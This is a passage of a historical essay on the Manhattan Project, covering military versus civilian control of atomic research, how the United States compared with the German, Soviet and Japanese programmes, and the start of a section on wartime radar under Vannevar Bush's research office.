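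The project was still uncertain when Bush reported in December. Physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better, but they couldn't be more certain without making enough for a bomb. Since June, the estimated amount needed for an efficient bomb had risen from 5–10 kilograms to about 25, which meant larger plants. Bush thought the programme would cost about $400 million and had a good chance of producing a bomb a month by the first half of 1945. The first test came only slightly late, in July 1945, but the cost had grown to more than four times his estimate.

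The army took charge of the bomb project in September 1942, three years and nine months after the discovery of fission, but Bush's office kept the research contracts until the following spring. From then on Groves settled most questions himself, with Conant as his scientific adviser. He also compartmentalized the laboratories' work so that each scientist learned only what his job required.

### Civilians still did the work

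Very few of the people who built the bomb were soldiers. The Army hired universities and companies to run its sites, as this table shows. The cost shares are from Ord, who used accounts through the end of 1945.

| Site | Purpose | Who ran it | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling bombs | University of California | 4% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | DuPont | 20% |
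| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium by gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide, in a plant that Kellogg's subsidiary Kellex designed | 26% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Separating uranium with magnets | Tennessee Eastman, in a plant that Stone & Webster built | 24% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium slightly by thermal diffusion | H. K. Ferguson | 1% |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | Making trial amounts of plutonium | University of Chicago, in a plant that DuPont built | 1% |

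Another 8% went to other facilities at Oak Ridge. The University of Chicago's main contribution was the Metallurgical Laboratory, where Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. The laboratory's budget came out of a separate 4% for research and development. British scientists worked at every site after their government reluctantly accepted American leadership (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*).

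K-25 and Y-12 were expensive because both had to separate uranium atoms that differ in weight by only about 1%. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a uranium gas through a porous barrier. The lighter molecules get through only slightly more often, so the gas has to pass through thousands of barriers in turn. Y-12 used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, with the lighter atoms following a tighter curve. Each machine collected only tiny amounts, so the plant needed hundreds of them.

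Construction accounted for about two thirds of the project's spending, and for 89% of the spending at K-25. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, accounted for about 8% of the project's total.

By Ord's figures, the programme used about 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, its most expensive year, and its total cost up to August 1945 equalled about 0.75% of one year's GDP. This was a huge sum for one invention, but the whole war cost as much every nine days. The United States spent about three times as much on tanks, and nearly as much on clothing as on tanks. In June 1944 contractors employed a little over 125,000 people on the project, about one in every five hundred American workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so roughly half a million worked on it at some point. By one estimate, between 6,000 and 10,000 of them were scientists. There were only several thousand uniformed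 staff.

Companies took part once the government agreed to bear the risk. The review committee wanted experienced firms to have "full responsibility and corresponding authority" for progress at their plants. Bush proposed contracts under which the government would pay for all the work and cover any resulting injury, damage or lawsuit. He reported a very slight chance that a reactor accident could destroy all life over a large area, and he expected claims for harm to arrive years later, when they would be hard to disprove. Union Carbide had declined even to lend Szilard graphite in 1939. Four years later it was preparing to operate the world's largest separation plant, with none of its stockholders' money at stake. DuPont took a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents.

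These firms also made important design decisions. DuPont's engineers gave the Hanford reactors room for about a third more uranium than the Chicago physicists' design required, and some of the physicists complained about the delay this caused. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, it soon lost power because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. The extra uranium made up for the loss. Groves could set deadlines and choose contractors, but decisions like DuPont's depended on engineering judgement that the Army did not have.

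### Uniforms at Los Alamos

Groves at first intended to put the scientists who designed the bomb under direct military control. He and Robert Oppenheimer, the Berkeley physicist he had chosen to direct Los Alamos, planned to run the laboratory as an Army post with the senior scientists as commissioned officers. Oppenheimer began joining the Army as a lieutenant colonel.

Early in 1943 Oppenheimer tried to recruit Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who were working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's radar laboratory, and both objected to the plan. They argued that research depends on junior people being able to tell senior ones that they are wrong, which is difficult when the senior person outranks them and can give orders. They also warned him that many of the physicists he needed would refuse to come. This was a serious threat because good physicists were scarce and could choose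 other war work.

In February Groves and Conant signed a compromise. Los Alamos would be a civilian laboratory under the University of California while it did research, and its scientists would become officers when it began large and dangerous experiments, no earlier than 1944. Bacher joined on condition that his resignation would take effect the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at the radar laboratory and came to Los Alamos as a consultant. Groves never made the scientists officers.

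The Army still controlled the fences, housing and mail, and later assigned many drafted technicians to the laboratory. But scientists chose the experiments, and Oppenheimer kept a weekly colloquium where staff from different groups discussed problems together, although Groves wanted their work kept compartmentalized. The scientists won this dispute because they could refuse to join the laboratory. Few of them had that option later, when they objected to how the government planned to use the bomb.

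### Keeping the Navy out

Army control also meant excluding the Navy, which had become interested in uranium first. At the Naval Research Laboratory, the physicist Philip Abelson was developing thermal diffusion, in which uranium-235 collects near the hot wall of a narrow column of liquid. The Navy wanted enriched uranium to fuel submarines. In 1942 Roosevelt told Bush to leave the Navy out of the bomb programme, and Groves, who visited the laboratory soon after taking command, thought the work was moving too slowly to matter. The two services exchanged little information after that, even though Purnell, an admiral, sat on the committee that oversaw Groves.

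In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress on thermal diffusion. The method could enrich uranium only slightly, not enough for a bomb, but feeding Y-12 this slightly enriched uranium would make it more productive. Groves had a plant built at Oak Ridge within months, using copies of the Navy's columns. Until then the project had treated the separation methods as rivals. Connecting them in series greatly improved their efficiency, according to Ord, and the thermal plant took only about 1% of the budget. Groves could probably have gained this advantage earlier if he had not kept the Navy at a distance.

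### Who decided to use the bomb

Officials began discussing targets long before most scientists knew of it. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee considered the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a target. Scientists whom Makhijani interviewed decades later recalled no discussions of targets among themselves until well into 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 when it became clear that Germany would not have a bomb, and security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why.

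Most of the armed forces had no more say than the scientists. According to a U.S. Army history of the decision, the strategic planners never considered the bomb in their deliberations because so few of them knew about it and nobody could guarantee it would work. Groves waited until the end of December 1944 to recommend telling certain commanders in the Pacific. The military takeover had given power to one engineering organisation and a few men at the top of the War Department, while the staffs who planned the invasion of Japan knew nothing about the weapon.

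In late April 1945 Groves became head of a group that selected targets (Atomic Archive). In May Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic policy. All eight members were civilians, including Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence served on the committee's scientific panel. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' houses.

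The strongest opposition came from Chicago. By 1943 the main work had moved to other sites, so the scientists who remained had time to think about what would happen after the war, as The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* points out. On 11 June 1945, a group under James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate, completed what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, because the basic science was widely known, and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. A surprise attack on Japan, they warned, would destroy the trust such an agreement required. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place. Franck knew what a new weapon could do because he had served in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War.

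The scientific panel considered a demonstration and advised against it. Its members could think of none likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions. The bomb might fail in front of an audience, and few bombs would be ready that summer. Those were good practical objections, but they did not address Franck's argument about the arms race.

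Szilard tried to petition the president. About seventy of the Chicago staff signed the 17 July version, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them (condition quoted in Glaser 2025). The petition went through official channels to Groves, who held on to it, and it probably never reached Truman. Groves also looked for a way to punish Szilard. According to the Nuclear Museum, he asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had disclosed secrets to the British, but found nothing he could use.

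Groves drafted the 25 July order to use the bomb, Stimson and George Marshall approved it, and the acting chief of staff signed it. It directed the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August, and more bombs as they became available. Truman had agreed to the plan but did not issue the order. Groves later described the president's part as a decision not to interfere. Wellerstein argued in 2025 that Truman never ordered the use of the bombs, though he did order the bombings to stop. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman required his express permission for any further bomb.

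Truman himself took full responsibility, and told Oppenheimer so when Oppenheimer said he had blood on his hands. The two accounts are compatible if the power to decide includes the power to stop a plan that subordinates have already started. Truman always had that power, and Stimson, also a civilian, used it to overrule Groves about where to drop the bomb. Groves wanted Kyoto at the top of the target list, but Stimson removed it because of its cultural importance and kept it off even though Groves raised it again several times.

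### Did the scientists give their influence away?

Samo Burja and Lerangis studied why Szilard and Niels Bohr failed to change nuclear policy, and concluded that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. In their view, prestige, expertise, sound arguments and access to powerful people are not enough. Understanding how government works improves the chances of success, but the outcome still depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

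Bohr is a good example because he had almost everything Szilard lacked. In 1944 he met Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping this would lead to an agreement on controlling it. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt was friendly and seemed to agree, but that September he and Churchill signed a secret memorandum in which they rejected the idea and called for inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets.

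In Palladium, Lerangis compares Szilard with Bush. When Lawrence pressed Bush in 1941 to speed up the uranium work, Bush replied that he was "running the show" and that Lawrence could use the proper channels or leave. Yet Bush had bypassed established organisations to create his own, and he later admitted that critics who called it a grab for money and authority were right. According to Lerangis, Bush succeeded because he understood Washington, had administrators ready to staff his plan, and left policy to the politicians. Szilard wanted a say in policy, and when he visited Byrnes in the spring of 1945 and suggested that scientists advise the Cabinet on the bomb, Byrnes took a dislike to him for wanting to make policy at all.

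The scientists had no authority over the bomb's use to hand to Groves in 1942. Szilard's only official position in 1940 was on a subcommittee that Lyman Briggs dissolved at its first meeting. By the autumn of 1941, Roosevelt had reserved policy for himself and a few advisers. A meeting of those advisers that December left international relations to the president and made Bush responsible only for technical liaison (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*). The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* therefore overstates the scientists' earlier control when it describes Szilard and other pioneers as losing it once they entered the Army's chain of command. The Army did take away their freedom to talk to one another, which made it harder for them to organise.

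Another difficulty for Burja and Lerangis is that the scientists disagreed. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence had formal access to the Interim Committee, and Bush and Conant were members of it. They supported using the bomb. The government ignored Szilard and Franck, but doing what they asked would have meant overruling its own scientific panel. It is hard to tell from this case how officials would have responded if the scientists had agreed.

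Scientists without the power to decide had also changed policy before. Mark Oliphant had no American post when he brought the British findings to Lawrence in 1941, and the two helped persuade Bush to back the bomb. Oliphant was telling officials that a weapon they wanted was within reach, whereas Szilard and Franck asked them to give up a weapon they already had, or to delay using it during a war. This suggests that scientists can be very influential when their advice helps governments do what they want to do anyway. Bohr's failure fits this, since neither Roosevelt nor Churchill wanted to share the secret.

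Szilard had a memorandum ready for Roosevelt when the president died in April 1945, and Szilard had no connection to Truman. This bad luck may also have mattered, but there is little reason to think Roosevelt would have accepted the proposal, since he had already rejected a similar one from Bohr, who was much more famous.

One wartime project is weak evidence for a general rule about influence. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons partly on the advice of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist with no decision-making power. Burja and Lerangis's word "reliably" is easier to defend, because advisers sometimes succeed but cannot count on it. The atomic scientists had no alternative when persuasion failed. By the summer of 1945 even a mass resignation would have come too late, because the material for the first bombs was nearly ready.

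### The return to civilian control

When the war ended, the Army still owned the plants, the laboratories and all the fissile material in the country. In October 1945 the War Department's supporters in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have given control of atomic energy to a part-time commission and a powerful administrator. Serving officers could have held any of these posts, and breaches of secrecy would have carried long prison sentences. The House committee at first held a single day of hearings on the bill. Bush and Conant supported it. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence did too, which angered many of their younger colleagues.

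Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos feared that the May-Johnson bill would make wartime military control permanent. They formed associations, wrote articles, gave lectures and went to Washington to explain nuclear physics to congressmen, many of whom were eager to learn. Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which put a full-time civilian commission in charge and later became law. Szilard was among the most energetic campaigners, and an angry Groves suspected him of writing McMahon's bill.

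The military regained some influence over the next few months. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets, and senators became more worried about security. Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg secured an amendment that gave the armed forces a formal voice. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over research and production on 1 January 1947, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Manhattan District spent its last months closing its accounts.

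Under the Act, five civilian commissioners controlled every reactor, laboratory and stock of fissile material, and no private person could own any of these. The armed forces kept several powers:

- A Military Liaison Committee of officers had a right to consult with the commission on all military uses of atomic energy. If it disagreed with a decision, it could appeal through the service secretaries to the president.
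- An officer had to head the commission's weapons division.
- The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, first under Groves, took over the Manhattan District's military functions, such as training crews to assemble bombs.
- The president could order the commission to deliver weapons or fissile material to the armed forces.

The Atlantic's article counts the Act as a success for the scientists, who stopped a bill supported by the War Department and the most famous physicists in the country. But they lost on secrecy. The Act automatically classified information about nuclear weapons, whoever discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. Palladium describes the result as "civilian—but not scientist—control". A committee of scientists, with Oppenheimer as its first chairman, advised the commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against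 a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered one anyway.

The people doing the work noticed less of a change. The University of California continued to run Los Alamos and Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge, while General Electric had already replaced DuPont at Hanford. The commission paid these contractors and spent most of its budget on weapons for the armed forces, so the military still shaped the programme as its chief customer. Civilians kept custody of the bombs at first, but presidents began transferring them to the armed forces in the 1950s. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954. The first large American nuclear power station opened three years later at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor developed from a Navy design for an aircraft carrier.

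## The same discovery in Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

The paper that announced fission came out in Berlin on 6 January 1939, and physicists in every major country could read it. Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all began work on uranium, but only the United States had a bomb by 1945. Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment". Germany is the most useful comparison because its army took charge of the research three years before the American army did, and then gave it up.

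### The German army moves first

In April 1939 Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle, physicists at Göttingen, wrote to the German education ministry about the new source of energy. The same month Paul Harteck, a chemist at Hamburg, wrote to Army Ordnance, the office that developed the army's weapons, that fission might produce a powerful explosive. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) quotes Harteck as saying decades later that pure science got no support in Germany and "The War Office had the money and so we went to them." Szilard approached the US Navy three months after Harteck's letter for much the same reason.

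The civilians reacted first. Abraham Esau, who was responsible for physics at the Reich Research Council, called a meeting of experts before the end of April. They formed a working group that became known as the Uranium Club, and Esau began to collect equipment and uranium. Army Ordnance took four months to reply to Harteck, but in the meantime it gathered publications on fission and, in June, set up a nuclear section under the physicist Kurt Diebner. No other country had a military office for nuclear power when the war began, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023).

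Ten days before war broke out, the army pushed the Research Council aside. It drafted the Göttingen physicists at the centre of Esau's club and took their equipment. In September it summoned the country's leading nuclear scientists to Berlin by military call-up. The German military therefore took over eight months after the discovery of fission, compared with three years and nine months in the United States.

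The army also took over much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, refused to become a German citizen and left for America, and Diebner replaced him. According to *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker, 2005), the society that owned the institute did not object to weapons research there, but it did object to Diebner as director because he fell below its scientific standards. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and probably the best theoretical physicist left in Germany, became the institute's adviser and soon had more influence over the research than Diebner.

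In practice the takeover changed little. The scientists kept their university posts and salaries, and within broad limits they chose their own research. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people in 22 institutes across 12 cities, with no graduate engineers and almost no industrial firms apart from the Auer Company, which refined uranium. About three quarters of the work was basic science. The project cost about 10 million marks between 1939 and 1945, or 0.5 per cent of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket. Army Ordnance had the power to direct the work but did not use it to build anything large. In 1941 it could not even stop the armed forces from drafting ten of the institute's younger staff, including nearly all the doctoral students on the uranium project.

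### The army withdraws

By December 1941 the war was going badly on the Eastern Front, and Hitler wanted more efficient arms production. Army Ordnance had to concentrate on projects that would produce results within about nine months, which the uranium project could not do.

In late February 1942 the army and the Research Council held an afternoon of lectures to show officials what nuclear power could do. Kant calls the lectures a curious success. They persuaded the audience that nuclear energy could be a weapon of the future, which brought in new money, but the senior military men concluded that Germany would not have a bomb in this war. The army ended its commitment, although it left some funding in place and Diebner kept his own research group. By July the Research Council was running the project again, and the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had its institute back. Heisenberg became the institute's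 director. The council's new president was Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, but Kant still calls the council a more or less civilian organisation.

Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met the scientists on 4 June 1942. According to Walker's *Selling Uranium* (2024), they risked losing their exemption from front-line service, so they began to "sell" their research. They emphasised how powerful atomic bombs would be and warned that the Americans were apparently working on them, but did not promise to deliver any. Speer decided to support the project generously. Popp and de Klerk emphasise how little the scientists wanted from him. Speer offered to build cyclotrons, the particle accelerators needed to make and study plutonium in the laboratory, at least as large as the American ones. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked the experience. Speer concluded that there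 would be no bomb during the war, so his support went to a reactor.

Three months later Groves took command of the American project. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) points out that autumn 1941 to mid-1942 was decisive for both sides, but in opposite ways. The Germans were not behind on reactors then. In the spring of 1942 an experiment in Leipzig produced about 1% more neutrons than it absorbed, which implied that a larger version could sustain a chain reaction. By Kant's dates, Fermi's team in Chicago got its first positive result a month later.

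### Why Germany gave up

The resources required are part of the answer. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) use Manhattan Project records in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* to estimate what Germany would have needed. By the end of the war, the plants at Oak Ridge were using close to 1% of American electricity. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States, so the same plants would have taken about 3% of its supply while it was under heavy bombing. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. Plutonium was more feasible, since the American plutonium plant at Hanford cost about half as much as the V-2 programme. They think Germany had a small chance of making a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940.

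In mid-1940, however, Germany had just defeated France. According to Walker's *Lightning War* (2024), uranium research had a low priority until the autumn of 1941 because powerful new weapons did not seem necessary. By the time the war had gone badly enough for Germany to want such weapons, it no longer had time to build them. American officials also thought a bomb would take years, but they expected the war to last long enough for the bomb to matter.

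The scientists also made technical mistakes. The moderator in a natural-uranium reactor has to be either very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Walther Bothe's measurements in Heidelberg suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and Army Ordnance chose heavy water. Almost all of it came from one plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord suspects that impurities spoiled Bothe's samples. But a reactor specialist who reviewed the decision in 1980 found that, even by Bothe's figure, a reactor would have worked with more graphite, so those who interpreted the figure were at least partly at fault. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the choice delayed Germany by two years.

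The army's weak direction made such problems worse. In the spring of 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice to use instead of graphite. According to a recent calculation, he needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide to start a chain reaction, but he received 185 kilograms. Kant says this was all the uranium available, while Popp and de Klerk blame Diebner and Heisenberg for withholding more. Shortage doesn't explain what happened later, when Germany shipped in 370 tonnes of uranium oxide after invading Belgium and gave none of it to the scientists.

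The German scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, which was their most serious gap. In a December 1939 report, Heisenberg correctly said that nearly pure uranium-235 would explode, but he pictured the bomb as a runaway reactor with slow neutrons. Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and Popp and colleagues add that no official asked for one. In August 1945 the British were secretly recording ten interned German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, when news of Hiroshima arrived. Heisenberg tried to calculate the critical mass and got it badly wrong, apparently because he had never done it before. Walker has argued that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed disagrees because British and American reports had by then covered critical mass, explosive yield and the risk of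 a bomb going off too early.

The loss of scientists contributed to this gap. A quarter of Germany's physics professors had to leave in 1933, and refugees from Nazi rule made the critical calculation in Birmingham. But the German project was too small to use all the physicists who remained, so a shortage of them cannot explain why it never grew.

Popp and de Klerk offer a more controversial explanation. They argue that the missed opportunities all delayed the work, too consistently to be a coincidence. They think Heisenberg, and to some extent Army Ordnance itself, avoided any visible success that might lead politicians to order a hopeless bomb programme. They admit they cannot prove this, because none of Army Ordnance's internal documents survive.

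There is evidence against the claim that the German physicists tried to keep their government from thinking about bombs. In 1941 Heisenberg's close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker drafted a patent application for a reactor that explained how to use its products as nuclear explosives. Max von Laue, another of the scientists at Farm Hall, wrote in 1959 that the story of physicists who had not wanted a bomb developed in conversations over meals there after Hiroshima, and that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view.

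Fear can explain much of the scientists' caution, even if they had no secret strategy. Esau warned his colleagues not to talk too much about a bomb, because they could end up behind barbed wire if they hadn't produced one after two years. In Washington, Briggs had worried only about an investigation by Congress. Officials in both countries had reasons not to promise a weapon they might fail to deliver, but Oliphant brought the Americans a calculation from abroad that made the promise look safer, and no one did the same for the Germans.

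The expected length of the war best explains why the army withdrew when it did, but without the calculation nobody could make a strong case for staying. Even with it, Germany would probably have failed to build a uranium bomb, and its best chance of a plutonium bomb had passed by the time Speer met the scientists.

### The Soviet Union starts again

Soviet work on fission began in civilian institutes. The physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, independently of Szilard, and the country had an official nuclear programme from 1939. Its scientists realised on their own that a bomb would need fast neutrons, but they made the error of considering only even mixtures of uranium and moderator for a reactor. In 1940 they calculated, correctly, that such a mixture would not work without enriched uranium. Szilard had found in July 1939 that arranging lumps of uranium in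 a lattice could avoid this problem, because neutrons could slow down in the graphite before they reached uranium again.

When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government moved its scientists to more urgent work. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist then serving in the air force, looked through Western journals and found that leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from this censorship, which was aimed at Germany, that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart fission research. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but American censorship was only just beginning then, so 1942 is more plausible. Soviet spies were also sending reports from Britain by this time, so Flerov's letter was at most one of several warnings.

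In 1943 the Soviet government gave the physicist Igor Kurchatov a laboratory in Moscow, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Its purpose was poorly concealed, and when a visiting physicist got lost, a local child directed him to the place "where they're making the atomic bomb."

Espionage saved this small group a lot of time. Reports that the British and Americans were designing reactors with natural uranium led the Soviet scientists to reconsider their even mixtures, and they found the lattice almost at once. They also learned about plutonium from spies, and only then noticed the paper on neptunium that the *Physical Review* had published three years earlier. But they still lacked materials. The country had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, and a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. A heavy-water reactor needed only one or two, but the Soviet Union had no plant that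 made heavy water.

The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible and removed the main reason for hesitating to pay for one. In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a special committee with priority over the country's materials and labour, including prisoners. Kurchatov continued to lead the scientific work. He later estimated that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

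The Americans also helped the Soviets by accident. The first edition of the Smyth Report included a sentence about the poisoning that had stopped the first Hanford reactor, but the second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the crash programme began. Political leaders, rather than the armed forces, took control of the work. Kurchatov answered to Beria, who answered to Stalin.

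### Japan's two projects

In Japan, the army and the navy supported separate research. The army worked with Yoshio Nishina at the Riken institute in Tokyo, and the navy later backed a group under Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto University. According to Ord, Japan made a moderate commitment in 1941, and its programme had about 100 researchers, roughly as many as the German one.

Japan had enough experimental physicists and equipment, including two of the world's 14 working cyclotrons in 1939, when Germany had only a very small accelerator. But it lacked uranium and spare industrial capacity. Among the five powers, uranium supply was a serious constraint only for Japan and the Soviet Union. Nishina's group tried to separate isotopes by thermal diffusion, the method that Abelson used for the US Navy, but never produced a useful amount of enriched uranium. An American air raid destroyed its apparatus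 in April 1945. Dividing scarce materials between two rival services must have made the work harder, though a single project would have faced the same shortages.

In 1943 a committee of physicists advised the Japanese navy that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States would probably not build one during the war. The German army had reached almost the same conclusion about its own prospects a year earlier. Both forecasts were reasonable for the countries that made them, but the Japanese physicists were wrong about the United States.

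### What five countries can show

| Country | Government uptake | Who directed the work | Staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 1939 | Research Council; Army Ordnance from August 1939; Research Council again from mid-1942 | Under 100 | No self-sustaining reactor and no bomb programme |
| United States | October 1939 | Civilian committees, then Bush; the Army from September 1942 | About 125,000 at the peak | Bombs in July and August 1945 |
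| Soviet Union | 1939, then a new start in 1943 | Scientists under Kurchatov; Beria's committee from August 1945 | About 50 in 1943 | Bomb in August 1949 |
| Britain | 1940 | Civilian scientists and officials | Small university teams at first | Joined the American project; own bomb in 1952 |
| Japan | 1941 | Army and navy, separately | About 100 researchers | No reactor and no bomb |

Early military leadership did not predict success. The German army took control first and gave up within three years, and Japan's armed forces sponsored that country's work but never got close to a bomb. The American army joined late, when the project needed factories built.

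Political commitment and industrial capacity fit the outcomes better, and a country needed both. Britain had the best early analysis of the bomb but could not spare the industry to build one during the war. Germany spent two billion marks on the V-2, so it could afford a large weapons project, but it never committed to building a bomb. The Soviet government had little commitment to uranium work and little industry to spare for it until 1945. Once it committed to a bomb and gave the project the resources it needed, the work took four years.

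Five countries in one war are a small sample, and they were not independent of one another. British calculations changed American policy, American secrets went to Moscow, and fear of a German bomb drove the British and American programmes. The United States was also the richest of the five and the only one whose factories were safe from bombing and invasion, so its success cannot show how much each advantage mattered. Governments spent heavily only after they had reason to believe that a bomb would work, so their commitment was partly a result of good prospects.

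The German case disproves the rule that the country whose army moves first will win, but it does not show that the army held the scientists back. The scientists had almost three more years under the civilian Research Council, and in February 1945 their last reactor, in a rock cellar in the village of Haigerloch, still fell just short of a chain reaction.

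## Wartime radar under civilian direction

The United States spent more on radar during the Second World War than on the atomic bomb. Both programmes depended on university physicists and were sponsored by Vannevar Bush's research office. The Army took charge of the bomb programme in 1942, but civilians directed the most advanced American radar research until the war ended. Radar is therefore a test case for whether a government at war will put soldiers in charge of any sufficiently important technology.

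### Pulses and wavelengths

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after time t comes from an object at a distance of ct/2. An aircraft 15 kilometres away returns an echo after one ten-thousandth of a second.

The width of a radar's beam limits how precisely it can locate a target. The width is roughly λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish one metre across produces a beam about 6 degrees wide. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres, the same beam needs an antenna 15 metres across, which no fighter could carry. Short wavelengths also made it easier to detect low-flying aircraft. British, German and American engineers understood these advantages in the 1930s, but the best available generator, the klystron, produced only about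 one watt at 10 centimetres.

### Military laboratories and a university invention

Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, so the basic discovery had been public for half a century when governments started funding radar. Military laboratories did much of the early work, in secret and often unaware of their foreign rivals. The US Naval Research Laboratory first detected an aircraft with radio pulses in December 1934, and the Navy had production sets on large warships by 1940.

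The US Army tried microwaves before the available tubes were good enough. Major William Blair of the Signal Corps wanted narrow beams to aim anti-aircraft guns, but his researchers could detect a ship at only 900 metres and a vehicle at 75. In 1936 they reluctantly adopted the Navy's longer-wave method.

British radar began in early 1935, when the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a civilian who ran a government radio research station, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft. He and his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that radio waves could not do this, but that an aircraft should reflect enough of them to reveal its position. They demonstrated this in February using a BBC transmitter, and the ministry paid for development. By 1939 a chain of stations on the east coast could detect aircraft more than 160 kilometres away.

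In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham working under an Admiralty contract, built a high-power microwave source called the cavity magnetron. In the magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle inside a copper block, past the openings of several hollow chambers. The electrons set up oscillations in the chambers, much as air blown across a bottle makes it hum, and the size of the chambers determines the wavelength. The magnetron soon produced kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, about a thousand times the klystron's output. At the same university, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were calculating the critical mass of uranium-235, partly because they were refugees and security rules kept them out of radar work.

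Britain had the magnetron but needed American laboratories and factories. After the fall of France, Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, led a mission to Washington with permission to disclose any British military secret in exchange for American ones. The US Army and Navy authorised the exchange in mid-September 1940, though neither expected to learn much about radar. On 19 September the physicist Edward Bowen showed a magnetron to Bush's microwave committee. In tests at Bell Telephone Laboratories, it produced about 15 kilowatts. At the end of the month the British visitors spent a weekend with the committee's chairman, Alfred Loomis, a lawyer turned physicist who ran a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. Together they chose three projects: radar for night fighters, radar for anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system.

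### Bush's research office

The microwave committee belonged to the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which Bush had persuaded Roosevelt to create that June. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by the economists Gross and Sampat (2022), the NDRC had eight members: Bush, four other scientists and scientific administrators, the commissioner of patents, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. They had authority to run their own laboratories but contracted with universities and companies instead, a radical step when the federal government funded almost no outside research except in agriculture.

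In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. OSRD could receive money directly from Congress and could develop equipment as well as research it. It also had a medical branch. Its scientific divisions worked fairly independently. OSRD's annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43, but it had only about 850 full-time paid employees at its peak because contractors did the research.

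Gross and Sampat argue in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023) that OSRD is a better model than the Manhattan Project for some modern research problems. OSRD worked on dozens of urgent problems at once, from malaria to rockets, whereas the Manhattan Project concentrated on one.

### The laboratory at MIT

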